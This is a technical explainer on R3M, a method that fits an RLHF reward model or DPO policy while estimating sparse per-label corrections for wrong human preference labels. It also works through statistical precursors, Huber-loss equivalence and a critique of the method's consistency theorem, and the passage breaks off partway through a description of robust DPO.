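# R3M: learning rewards from human preferences when some labels are wrong

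## Preference labels, wrong labels and the idea of sparse outliers

R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF) is a method for learning a reward function from human preferences when some labels are wrong. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI model against a reward learned from human judgments. R3M gives each judgment its own correction term and fits the reward and the corrections together, with a penalty that keeps most of the terms at zero. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, released in June 2024 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Six of the seven authors worked at Georgia Tech and one at Amazon. The method is unrelated to a 2022 visual representation for robots that is also called R3M.

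### From labels to a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), Lambert (2025) describes the basic three-step recipe for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally use reinforcement learning to steer the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of post-training. Lambert notes that preference data tend to be noisier than instruction-tuning data.

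Those data consist of preference pairs: two outputs, with a label recording which one the annotator preferred. For a simulated robot the outputs are short stretches of movement, and for a language model they are usually two answers to the same prompt. The reward model takes one output and returns one number. Suppose it gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5, and the annotator preferred A. The margin, written m, is the reward of the labelled winner minus the reward of the labelled loser, so here m = 1.5. The Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the 1950s about paired comparisons, turns that margin into a probability by way of the sigmoid function:

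P(the observed label) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

For a margin of 1.5, this probability is 0.82, so on the model's current scores about four in five annotators should pick A. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log σ(m), averaged over all the pairs. The loss on this pair is 0.20. If the annotator had picked B, the margin would have been −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the next training step would have raised B's reward relative to A's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

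Once the reward model is trained, the reinforcement learning stage usually uses PPO (proximal policy optimization). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective, given in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model from before this stage. PPO uses the reward model's scores rather than the human labels, so it also optimises for any errors the reward model learned from those labels.

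Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that a language model implicitly defines a reward. This reward is β times the log of the ratio of the probability the language model gives an answer to the probability the reference model gives it, where the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to the reference model. When the difference between the two answers' rewards replaces m, the same cross-entropy loss trains the language model directly on the preference labels. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14.

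### What a wrong label does

The harm comes from the shape of the loss, −log σ(m). A label pushes on its margin m in proportion to the size of the loss's slope, which is 1 − σ(m).

| Margin m | Probability of the label | Loss | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

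When the model is confident about a pair, a label that agrees with it has almost no effect on the gradient, while a label that contradicts it has nearly the largest effect possible. At a margin of 4 in either direction, the contradicting label counts about 55 times as much as the agreeing one. This weighting is sensible if the labels are right, because it focuses training on pairs the model still gets wrong. But a wrong label pushes the model away from the true preference, and the better the model has learned that preference, the stronger the push. DPO has the same problem because its gradient, as *Direct Preference Optimization* describes it, weights each example by how badly the implicit reward misorders the two answers.

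A single label's pull on the margin never exceeds 1, so one bad label can't ruin a large dataset, but many can do damage. If 95 of 100 annotators prefer the first of two answers, the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.95, at a margin of 2.94. If ten of those 95 click the wrong button, the best margin drops to 1.73. The first answer still ranks higher, but the learned gap has shrunk by two fifths, and the order could have flipped if the true preference had been closer to even. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair this often, but wrong labels on one pair also distort the margins of similar pairs, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Bukharin and colleagues remark, without measuring the effect, that training to reduce the loss on the outliers makes the model underfit the clean data.

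Bukharin and colleagues attribute wrong labels to ambiguity, lack of training, personal bias and malice. RLHF is often used for tasks where nobody can write down a precise standard, so annotators contradict each other and themselves. An untrained annotator judging a household robot might prefer the run that finishes the chore fastest and overlook damage to the furniture. Someone with an agenda might deliberately mark hate speech as acceptable when labelling data for a content-moderation system.

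These causes produce different patterns of error. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for ambiguity, since two answers of nearly equal quality have a margin near zero, which gives either label a probability near one half. The hurried robot judge is a harder case, because that annotator will make the same mistake on every pair where speed and safety conflict. R3M assumes that bias and error affect only a fraction of the labels, but it doesn't restrict which ones. Statisticians call such corruptions sparse outliers. Slips of the mouse fit that description well, and so does sabotage by someone who has labelled only a small share of the data.

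### One correction per label

Suspicious labels could be removed before training. The two works that Bukharin and colleagues consider closest to their own do something like this, filtering the data by confidence in each label. But the detector has to learn from the same bad labels. Several wrong labels can shift the fit so far that none of them looks unusual, which statisticians call masking. They can also make correct labels look wrong, which is called swamping. The alternative is to estimate the errors and the preferences at the same time, and researchers had worked out how to do that for paired comparisons a decade before R3M.

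Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, wanted to rank items such as video clips from comparisons made by paid strangers online, some of whom answer carelessly or dishonestly. Their method, Robust HodgeRank, extends an earlier conference paper of theirs. Each item i has an unknown score θᵢ, and a comparison Y between items i and j should roughly equal θᵢ − θⱼ. To each comparison they add an outlier term γ of its own, and they minimise the sum over all comparisons of

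½(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ − Y)² + λ|γ|

The second part is an l1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute value and sets small terms to exactly zero. A comparison gets a nonzero γ only if it differs from the fitted score difference by more than λ. Beyond that point, its loss grows linearly instead of quadratically, so the method is equivalent to using a loss function that Peter Huber had proposed for robust regression.

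In simulations with 16 items, Xu and colleagues reversed a random share of the comparisons and tested whether the method could identify them. Their score was the probability that the method ranked a reversed comparison as more suspicious than a correct one. With 2,000 comparisons, the score was 0.998 when a fifth were reversed, 0.956 when two fifths were, and 0.493, about chance, when half were. The first two scores are impressive, but 16 items make only 120 possible pairs, so each pair was compared about 17 times on average. A preference dataset for a language model typically has one label per pair, so an error can show up only as a conflict with labels on other pairs.

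With the squared loss, Xu and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1 for labels of +1 and −1. A label that contradicts the fitted order then gets a correction, as it should. But a correct label also gets one whenever the two scores differ by more than 2, because the squared loss penalizes a score difference that exceeds the label, even in the right direction. The cross-entropy loss avoids this because a large margin in the direction of the label adds almost nothing to it.

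*Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2015) came closer to a reward model by replacing each item's free score with a function of its features, βᵀφ, where φ describes an image and the weights β are the same for all images (this β is unrelated to the constant in DPO). The learned function can score images nobody has compared, and it makes wrong labels easier to find. One experiment used 600 comparisons among 300 face images. With a free score for every image, the scores can fit 299 of the 600 degrees of freedom in the data, which leaves 301 in which a contradiction can show. With 55 shared features, about 545 remain. When roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong, the version with features predicted the age ranking clearly better.

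This argument leads to the opposite conclusion for a neural network with more weights than labels. Such a network may be able to fit the wrong labels, in which case the correction terms would not identify them. The linear theory does not rule this out.

Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that an outlier need not be a mistake. In one of their examples, annotators choose which of two characters is more interesting, the Monkey King of Chinese legend or the Cookie Monster of *Sesame Street*. If most annotators grew up with the Cookie Monster, the vote of someone who loves the Monkey King counts as an outlier. The method recovers a consensus and cannot tell dissent from error. R3M has the same limitation, since it uses only the two outputs and the label.

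Fu and colleagues had tried the Bradley-Terry model on their task and found it much worse, because it did nothing about outliers. In their conclusion, they proposed building the model into their own framework, an idea that in hindsight resembles R3M in outline.

The logistic version already existed. Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, a Stanford master's report by Julie Tibshirani, added one term per example to logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label; her adviser Christopher Manning co-authored the 2014 version. She took the idea from She and Owen's work on linear regression. An example has features x and a label y of 0 or 1, and the model's probability of a 1 becomes σ(θᵀx + γ), where γ is the example's own "shift parameter". Training maximises

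Σ [ y log σ(θᵀx + γ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θᵀx + γ)) ] − λ Σ |γ|

The shift γ should stay at zero unless an example is mislabelled, in which case it can move the example to the other side of the sigmoid so that the weights θ don't have to fit the wrong label. At test time, the model uses only θ, without the shifts.

The formula also applies to preferences if x is the features of the preferred output minus those of the other output, and every y is 1. Then θᵀx is the margin of a linear reward function, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with one penalised correction per pair. This is R3M's objective for a linear reward, up to the scaling of the penalty.

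Tibshirani tested the method on named-entity recognition, in this case deciding whether a word in a text refers to a person. The training labels came from a single online worker of about average reliability, and the test labels came from researchers. Ordinary logistic regression reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81.19, and adding shift parameters raised it to 83.22. Nearly all of the gain was in recall, which rose from 85.87 to 90.47. A rival model that estimates one label-flipping rate for each class barely improved on ordinary logistic regression, because its flipping rates went to zero during training. But a simple filter that discards examples whose neighbours have a different label scored 83.04, so on this task joint estimation was only slightly better than cleaning the data first. In a simulation with 30% of the negative labels flipped at random, the filter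 reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the shift parameters and 79.6% for no correction.

The method helped less when the errors lay close to the boundary between the classes, where logistic regression is already lenient. In RLHF, ambiguous pairs produce errors of this kind. The gain was also small when a rule-based program had made the labels (77.12 to 78.06), probably, Tibshirani suggests, because programs repeat the same mistake on similar examples. The untrained robot judge makes errors of this second kind. The shifts helped most when there were many clear mistakes that did not resemble one another.

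The R3M paper cites none of these three precursors. It does cite Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso, the general technique of l1-penalised regression, but he is not the Tibshirani behind one of the precursors. Neither the idea of a sparse correction for each comparison nor its logistic form was new in 2024. Bukharin and colleagues extend the idea to neural reward models in RLHF, where the ultimate concern is the behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward, and to DPO, where the correction goes into the language model's own loss. The objective in the Tibshirani precursor is convex, so it has no false minima and standard software can find the best fit. Replacing θᵀx with a neural network removes that guarantee.

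## How R3M corrects labels while it learns the reward

R3M adds one number to the margin of each preference pair. If m is the margin and δ is the pair's perturbation factor, the model becomes

P(the observed label) = σ(m + δ)

When δ is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A positive δ raises the label's probability without changing the rewards. For example, if the labelled winner's reward is 3 points below the loser's, the label has a probability of 0.05 when δ is zero, 0.50 when δ is 3, and 0.95 when δ is 6. For a simulated robot, the reward of a stretch of movement is the discounted sum of the rewards at each time step, and m is the difference between two such sums.

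Bukharin and colleagues treat each δ as a fixed, unknown number rather than a draw from a distribution of errors, so it can take any value, including one that a saboteur chose. They write that annotators tend to err when δ is strongly negative, which makes sense if m compares the truly better output with the worse one. But in the training data, m compares the labelled winner with the labelled loser, so a wrong label there needs a positive δ.

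The corrections need a price. There are as many of them as there are labels, and if they cost nothing, large values of δ would make every label nearly certain and leave the reward model with nothing to learn. R3M therefore minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

The second part is the l1 penalty, which replaces a count of the nonzero corrections because that count would be much harder to minimise. Its weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it lets more corrections differ from zero. Bukharin and colleagues write the penalty outside the average in their overall objective, so λ there must be n times smaller to have the same effect. Their theorem uses that scale, but their algorithm uses the per-pair formula above.

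### Two alternating steps

The best corrections depend on the rewards and the best rewards depend on the corrections, so R3M updates them in turn. It samples a pair, computes m with the current reward model, and finds the δ that minimises the loss on that pair. Raising δ a little lowers the cross-entropy part at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The increase pays for itself until the two rates are equal, which happens when

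σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ, or m + δ = log(1/λ − 1)

If the label's probability is already at least 1 − λ, even the first bit of correction costs more than it saves, and δ stays at zero. A negative δ never helps, because it would make the observed label less probable and incur the penalty as well. The solution is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

R3M then holds δ fixed and takes one gradient step on the reward model's weights. This is the usual cross-entropy step, except that the loss gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 1 − σ(m + δ) instead of 1 − σ(m). The next time the pair comes up, R3M computes a new δ from the new margin.

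Bukharin and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, and the formula supports this. Training has to compute both rewards anyway. Each δ then takes a subtraction and a comparison with zero, since log(1/λ − 1) is the same for every pair. The loss on one pair is a strictly convex function of a single variable with a known minimum, so no inner search is necessary. The program also doesn't have to store the corrections between steps, because each depends only on the current margin.

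### A cap on each label's pull

Several consequences follow by calculation from these equations. R3M flags a pair, meaning that it gives the pair a δ above zero, exactly when the reward model gives the label a probability below 1 − λ. The correction raises that probability to 1 − λ and no further. The remaining pull is therefore λ for every flagged pair, however badly the label contradicts the rewards. An unflagged pair keeps its ordinary pull, σ(−m), which is at most λ. Both cases fit one formula:

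pull = min(σ(−m), λ)

So the algorithm doesn't need the perturbation factors. R3M is gradient descent on a loss that equals cross-entropy for margins above log(1/λ − 1) and continues below that point as a straight line with slope −λ. The constant slope caps each label's influence at λ.

The table shows this for three margins and two values of λ. Bukharin and colleagues set λ to around 0.75 for language models and as low as 0.1 for some robot tasks.

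| Margin m | Pull, cross-entropy | δ, λ = 0.75 | Pull, λ = 0.75 | δ, λ = 0.1 | Pull, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 2.70 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.75 | 5.20 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.75, R3M flags pairs with a margin below −1.10. It therefore flags the label at −3, reducing its pull by about a fifth, but not the mild disagreement at −0.5. At λ = 0.1, the threshold rises to +2.20, and R3M flags all three pairs, including the one where the reward model and the annotator clearly agree. A flagged label is therefore not necessarily wrong. At λ = 0.5, R3M flags exactly the pairs that the reward model orders against the label. When λ is below 0.5, it also flags nearly every pair at the start of training, because all the margins are close to zero.

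R3M keeps every flagged pair, and each one affects the learned reward at least as much as any unflagged pair. If a flagged pair's label is wrong, it still pushes the reward in the wrong direction. R3M changes how much the labels count relative to one another. Under cross-entropy, the label at −3 counts eight times as much as the one at +2. That ratio falls to about six at λ = 0.75 and to one at λ = 0.1, where the labels count almost equally.

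In the earlier example of a 95-to-5 vote, ten misclicks cut the learned reward margin under cross-entropy from 2.94 to 1.73. With the same misclicks, R3M gives a margin of 1.88 at λ = 0.75 and 2.34 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1 the margin is 4.02, well above the original. R3M assigns the same δ to all 15 minority votes, although ten are misclicks and five are real disagreements. The cap also raises the margin when nobody has misclicked, from 2.94 to 3.19 at λ = 0.75 and to 5.24 at λ = 0.1.

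So the cap preserves the majority's ordering but exaggerates its strength, because R3M treats part of the ordinary disagreement as error. This matters for PPO because doubling all the rewards halves the relative weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, unless the developers retune it. The distortion may be small when the classes are far apart. In simulations from *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013), almost all the shift parameters stayed at zero when the data contained no errors, and the model did no worse than ordinary logistic regression. That result is only mildly reassuring, because preference data contain many close calls.

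### Huber's estimator and its weakness

Statisticians had already found a serious weakness in this kind of correction. In *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, She and Owen (2010) studied linear regression with one extra parameter γ per observation, so that y = xᵀβ + γ + noise, where β holds the regression coefficients. With an l1 penalty on the γs, fitting also alternates between two easy steps. The first runs ordinary least squares on y − γ, and the second sets each γ to zero if the observation's residual is smaller than λ and otherwise to the residual shrunk by λ. As with Robust HodgeRank, this is equivalent to Huber's estimator, which caps each residual's influence at λ.

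Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of zero. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to push the estimate arbitrarily far off. Here a single observation is enough, and its share approaches zero as the dataset grows. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, explain that such estimators resist unusual values of y but not unusual values of x. An observation affects β through its residual multiplied by x, and the cap limits only the residual. A point with an extreme x is called a high-leverage point.

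She and Owen show the effect on an artificial dataset of 75 observations that statisticians use as a hard test. The first ten are outliers, each shifted by 10. The next four also have extreme inputs, but their y values are correct. The l1 method gave corrections of about −8 to −10 to the four good points and none to the ten outliers. The outliers masked one another and swamped the good points. Tuning λ could not fix this, because the method wrongly corrected the four good points at every value in the relevant range.

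They then replaced the l1 step with a rule that leaves small residuals alone and removes large ones completely. This rule identified exactly the ten outliers, with estimated shifts between 9.7 and 10.8. It corresponds to a nonconvex penalty, one that stops growing once a correction is large. With this penalty, the fit can settle in a poor local solution, so She and Owen start most of their procedures from a preliminary robust regression.

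The algebra carries over to R3M, since in both cases eliminating the l1-penalised corrections leaves a loss with a capped pull. The breakdown point of zero does not carry over directly, because it depends on corrupted inputs, whereas R3M assumes that only the label may be wrong. A preference label also can't be off by an arbitrary amount, and even under plain cross-entropy its pull never exceeds 1. But leverage still has a counterpart in R3M, because the step that a pair causes in the reward model's weights is its pull multiplied by the gradient of the margin with respect to those weights, and R3M caps only the pull. A mislabelled pair whose two outputs differ in some extreme way can therefore still move the weights a long way.

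Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved a closer result for classification in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* They analysed a "Huberised" logistic loss, which works out to be exactly R3M's loss after δ is eliminated, with their threshold τ in place of λ. For any threshold, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which the best linear classifier under this loss does no better than guessing once some labels are randomly flipped, even if the inputs are left unchanged. This happens because the loss is still convex and keeps rising as a label becomes less plausible, so enough wrong labels can outweigh the right ones.

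This is a worst case. Menon and colleagues say that real data may be less difficult and that nonlinear models are unlikely to fail so completely. Their experiments don't establish how well R3M would perform. In the synthetic test, they set the threshold to 1, where their Huberised loss is the same as the logistic loss. In image classification on the CIFAR-10 dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, a network reached 61.4% accuracy with cross-entropy and 56.7% when they also clipped its gradients. They consider clipping similar to Huberising, but clipping rescales a whole batch at once, while R3M caps each pair separately. A more informative result is the 83.6% accuracy reached with a variant of the loss that levels off, so that a label that strongly contradicts the model loses nearly all its influence on training instead of keeping a constant amount.

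Statisticians call this property "redescending". Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne proved in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) that DPO and several of its robust variants lack it. They did not analyse R3M, but it lacks the property too, because under the cap formula the pull of an increasingly implausible label approaches λ rather than zero. Their own method multiplies the pull by a power of the label's probability, so the pull falls to zero as the label becomes more implausible.

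In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1, with a nonconvex penalty for departures from 1. They cite She and Owen's work as their reason for avoiding the l1 penalty. A label with weight 1 trains the model as in DPO, one with weight ½ has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as its opposite, so a flipped label can still train the model toward the correct preference. They describe R3M as the existing method closest in structure to theirs, but R3M can only weaken a flipped label's effect.

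Early in training, many labels that contradict the model are correct, and the model is wrong. A method that ignores or reverses such labels risks locking in the model's mistakes, which is why Luo and colleagues begin with an ordinary DPO fit. With λ = 0.75, correct labels keep most of their influence and can still fix the model's mistakes, but wrong labels keep most of their influence too.

### R3M-DPO

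The extension to DPO requires no new idea: DPO's implicit reward takes the place of the reward model's score. Let π be the probability that the trained model gives an answer, π_ref the probability that the reference model gives it, and h the difference between the two answers' log-ratios:

h = log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]

With DPO's constant β, the margin is m = βh, and R3M-DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

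−log σ(βh + δ) + λ|δ|

The best correction is again δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − βh, 0), and the gradient step now changes the language model itself. DPO's gradient for a pair is β(1 − p) times the direction that makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, where p is the label's probability (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *When Human Preferences Flip*). In R3M-DPO, the factor 1 − p becomes min(1 − p, λ).

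FA-DPO estimates the chance that each label is flipped from features such as the lengths of the answers and how improbable they are under the model. It can therefore learn, for example, that annotators err more often on long answers, and apply this to other long answers. R3M's δ depends only on the pair's own margin, so nobody has to guess which features cause errors, but R3M also can't learn patterns in the errors.

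In R3M-DPO, a smaller β leads to fewer flagged pairs for the same shift in the language model. At λ = 0.75, a pair is flagged when βh < −1.10, which means that training has shifted the odds between the two answers against the label by a factor of more than 3^(1/β). That factor is 9 for β = 0.5 and 59,049 for β = 0.1. Because these are probabilities of whole answers, a factor of 59,049 over 100 tokens amounts to only 1.12 per token.

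At λ = 0.1, β has the opposite effect. R3M-DPO then flags a pair until training has shifted the odds in favour of the label by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is 81 for β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1. The condition doesn't depend on β only when λ = 0.5. A smaller β also lets the language model move further from the reference model, which offsets part of the effect if training lasts long enough.

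The length of training also affects how many pairs are flagged. Luo and colleagues point out that margins grow as a model becomes more confident, so a fixed λ flags a growing share of pairs. For R3M, the cap formula implies that this happens when λ is above 0.5, because more of the contradicted labels cross the threshold. When λ is below 0.5, growing margins also remove the flag from pairs on which the model and the label agree. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all the margins, which also cancels β. R3M uses the raw margins, so its share of flagged pairs depends on λ, the scale of the rewards and when training stops, as well as on how many labels are wrong.

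## What the theorem proves and when errors are not sparse

Bukharin and colleagues support R3M with a theorem. They state in their abstract that the method can "consistently learn the underlying reward and identify outliers" if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. But the penalty in the theorem is so high that R3M corrects nothing, so the theorem describes the ordinary reward-model fit.

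### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers a simplified case with finite numbers of states (prompts), |S|, and actions (answers), |A|. The reward is a table with one number for each prompt-answer pair, and each of the n comparisons is between two answers to the same prompt. The true rewards sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most a constant B. At most s labels have a nonzero true perturbation δ*, whose absolute value is at most a constant C. B and C may not grow with n, but s may.

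Let m* be the true margin of a pair, m̂ the learned margin and δ̂ the learned perturbation factor. With λ = 1/n, the theorem states that with high probability

(1/n) Σ (m̂ − m\*)² + (1/n) Σ (δ̂ − δ\*)² ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s + C₀|S||A|) / n

where C₀ is a constant and γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−√2B−C) + e^(√2B+C)). The left side adds the average squared error of the margins to that of the perturbation factors. On the right, the term in s is the cost of corruption, and the term in |S||A| is the usual cost of estimating that many rewards from n noisy labels. Ordinary RLHF on clean labels already has an error of order |S||A|/n. If s is no larger than |S||A|, corruption therefore leaves the order of the error unchanged.

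The proof has four steps:

1. The learned rewards and corrections minimise the penalised loss, so their loss is no higher than that of the true values.
2. Since rewards and perturbations are bounded, label probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ. Estimates far from the truth would therefore have a higher loss, unless the loss already slopes downward at the truth.
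3. The slope with respect to any single δ is at most 1/n. If λ is at least that large, the penalty outweighs anything the fit could gain by correcting uncorrupted pairs. Only the s corrupted pairs then add to the error, which gives the term in s/n.
4. The slope with respect to the rewards comes from random variation in the labels and has a size of about √(|S||A|/n). Squaring it gives the other term. This step comes from a 2023 paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao on RLHF with clean labels.

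The s/n term is why s must grow more slowly than n. If s = √n, the corrupted share falls from 1% at 10,000 pairs to 0.1% at a million, and the term goes to zero, but if the share stays at 1%, the term never shrinks. A better proof could not remove this limit. If every prompt has just two answers and a saboteur has supplied all the labels for 1% of the prompts, no method can recover the rewards for those prompts from the labels.

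### What λ = 1/n does

The problem with λ takes a few lines of algebra, which the reader can repeat. The theorem's λ is on a scale n times smaller than the algorithm's, so λ = 1/n there is λ = 1 in the algorithm, where the loss on each pair becomes

−log σ(m + δ) + |δ|

Increasing a correction δ lowers the penalized loss only while 1 − σ(m + δ) is above λ. Here λ is 1 and 1 − σ(m + δ) is always below 1, so every estimated correction δ̂ is zero. R3M then reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with a limit on the size of the rewards.

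The bound therefore also holds for ordinary RLHF, the method R3M is supposed to improve on, so it can't show an advantage for R3M. This is mildly good news for ordinary RLHF, since a few corrupted labels of bounded size don't change the order of its error.

The claim about identifying outliers doesn't follow either. If every δ̂ is zero, the second term on the left is the average of δ*², which is at most sC²/n. This term shrinks because corrupted labels are rare, even though the estimator flags none of them.

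Choosing a smaller λ would not make the proof apply to R3M as people use it. Step 3 requires λ, on the algorithm's scale, to be at least 1 − σ(m̂ + δ*) for every pair. For an uncorrupted pair, δ* is zero, and this is the same condition under which R3M leaves the pair unflagged. So the proof covers only values of λ at which R3M flags no uncorrupted pair. In the robot experiments, Bukharin and colleagues chose values between 0.1 and 0.9. At such values R3M will flag some uncorrupted labels, because under the Bradley-Terry model even careful annotators sometimes contradict a correct reward. Bukharin and colleagues kept λ = 1/n in the version that NeurIPS published.

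The theorem's label probabilities are also flawed, because they add up to 1 only when δ is zero. Let d be the first answer's reward minus the second's. The model gives the label "first is better" a probability of σ(d + δ) and the label "second is better" a probability of σ(−d + δ). With d = 0 and δ = 2, each is 0.88. The model therefore doesn't define how annotators produce corrupted labels, although step 4 depends on the labels following the model. Changing the second probability to σ(−d − δ) fixes this, because δ then shifts probability towards one particular answer instead of whichever one the annotator chose. But the slope with respect to each δ is still below 1/n, so the repaired estimator makes no corrections either.

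### How large the bound is

If B = C = 1, then γ is about 0.075 and 4/γ² is about 704. With 1% of the labels corrupted, the corruption term alone is 704 × 4 × 0.01, or about 28. But the average squared error of the margins can't exceed 8, because the true and learned reward tables, treated as vectors, each have length at most 1, so they are at most 2 apart and no margin can be off by more than 2√2. Even ignoring the other term, the bound is informative only when fewer than about 0.28% of the labels are corrupted. Step 2 also omits a factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion, and restoring it raises the corruption term from about 28 to about 113.

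Setting C = 1 also allows only weak corruption. With B = 1, the largest possible true margin is 1.41, which gives the wrong label a probability of 0.20. A perturbation of 1 raises that to 0.40. Modeling a saboteur who picks the wrong answer 99% of the time at that margin takes a perturbation of about 6, and setting C = 6 raises the corruption term above 400,000.

The order of the bound, which theorists usually care about more than its constants, doesn't help for language models. If a dataset has n different prompts, each with one labelled pair of answers, then |S||A| is at least 2n, and the second term does not shrink as n grows. The fixed limit B also restricts rewards severely when the table is large. With B = 1 and 20,000 combinations of prompt and answer, the root-mean-square reward is at most 0.007.

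Bukharin and colleagues say their analysis extends to rewards that are linear in a set of features, and to neural networks when the true reward is smooth, but they don't work out either case. In the linear case, the number of feature weights could replace |S||A|, which would make the second term useful again. But the slope with respect to each δ is below 1/n for any reward model, so λ = 1/n would still rule out every correction.

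### A fixed share of wrong labels

Luo and colleagues accept that R3M is consistent when outliers are sparse enough, but object to the assumption that they are sparse. They point out that the share of wrong labels in preference data doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. This seems right for slips and misunderstandings. If annotators misread 5% of the first 10,000 pairs, there is no obvious reason for them to misread fewer of the next 10,000.

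They also prove a limit on finding flipped labels. Suppose someone knows the true reward and must decide whether a single label was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. At margin m, even the best rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 50% at a margin of 0, 18% at 1.5 and 5% at 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs takes margins of order log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. R3M's theorem assumes bounded margins, so under the equal-odds assumption no method could find every flip in a large dataset, and at best it could find the clear-cut ones.

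Recovering the reward is an easier task, and the evidence there favours R3M's idea. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences with a linear reward and flipped labels at random. They compared the ordinary fit with a logistic fit that has one l1-penalised correction per comparison, which is essentially R3M without the neural network. They tuned the penalty on clean validation labels. The table gives the error in the estimated weights relative to the size of the true weights.

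| Labels flipped | Ordinary fit | Fit with l1 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.466 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.252 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.302 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.406 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.611 |

The gains are large at every flip rate above zero, even though these errors are not sparse. Almost all of the gain is in the scale of the estimated weights rather than their direction. Averaged over the four flip rates, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 radians for the ordinary fit and 0.377 with corrections. In this design, random flips shrink the ordinary estimate without changing its direction, and the corrections enlarge it again. The poor result at 0% is consistent with this explanation, since there were no flips to cause shrinkage.

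The l1 fit can improve the estimated weights even when most of its flags are wrong. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. The l1 fit flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the correct ones, so only 19% of its flags were right. Its estimated weights were still closer in direction to the true weights, at an angle of 0.121 compared with 0.150 for the ordinary fit.

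Label errors also affect the scale and order of neural reward models' scores differently. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports results for ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data with increasing shares of labels swapped at random. The average margin halved with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and with 33% swapped for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). With 30% swapped, DeBERTa still ordered more than 61% of test pairs correctly, and it fell to chance only at 50%. If random errors mostly shrink the margins, a robust loss has fewer ranking mistakes to correct than the error rate suggests.

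Other theorists assume that a fixed fraction ε of the comparison pairs is corrupt. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) seek a near-optimal policy from a fixed dataset of this kind in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, one of the two works that Bukharin and colleagues consider closest to their own. The corruption can come from an adversary or human noise, and it can change the recorded trajectories as well as the labels. This problem is harder than R3M's, which takes the two outputs as given, because altered inputs also make Huber's estimator fail in regression. Nika, Mandal and colleagues extend the setting to several agents with separate preferences in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

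*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) uses a technique closer to R3M's. Its estimator learns a user's preferences from rankings and gives each ranking its own l1-penalised correction. The estimator's error grows in proportion to ε, up to logarithmic factors. The error matches the rate for clean data when the number of corrupted rankings grows only logarithmically, which is again a sparsity condition.

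### Robust DPO and a known flip rate

If annotators flip every label with the same known probability ε, below one half, a simple correction removes the bias. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced it in 2024 as robust DPO, or rDPO. With ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), the loss for a pair is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

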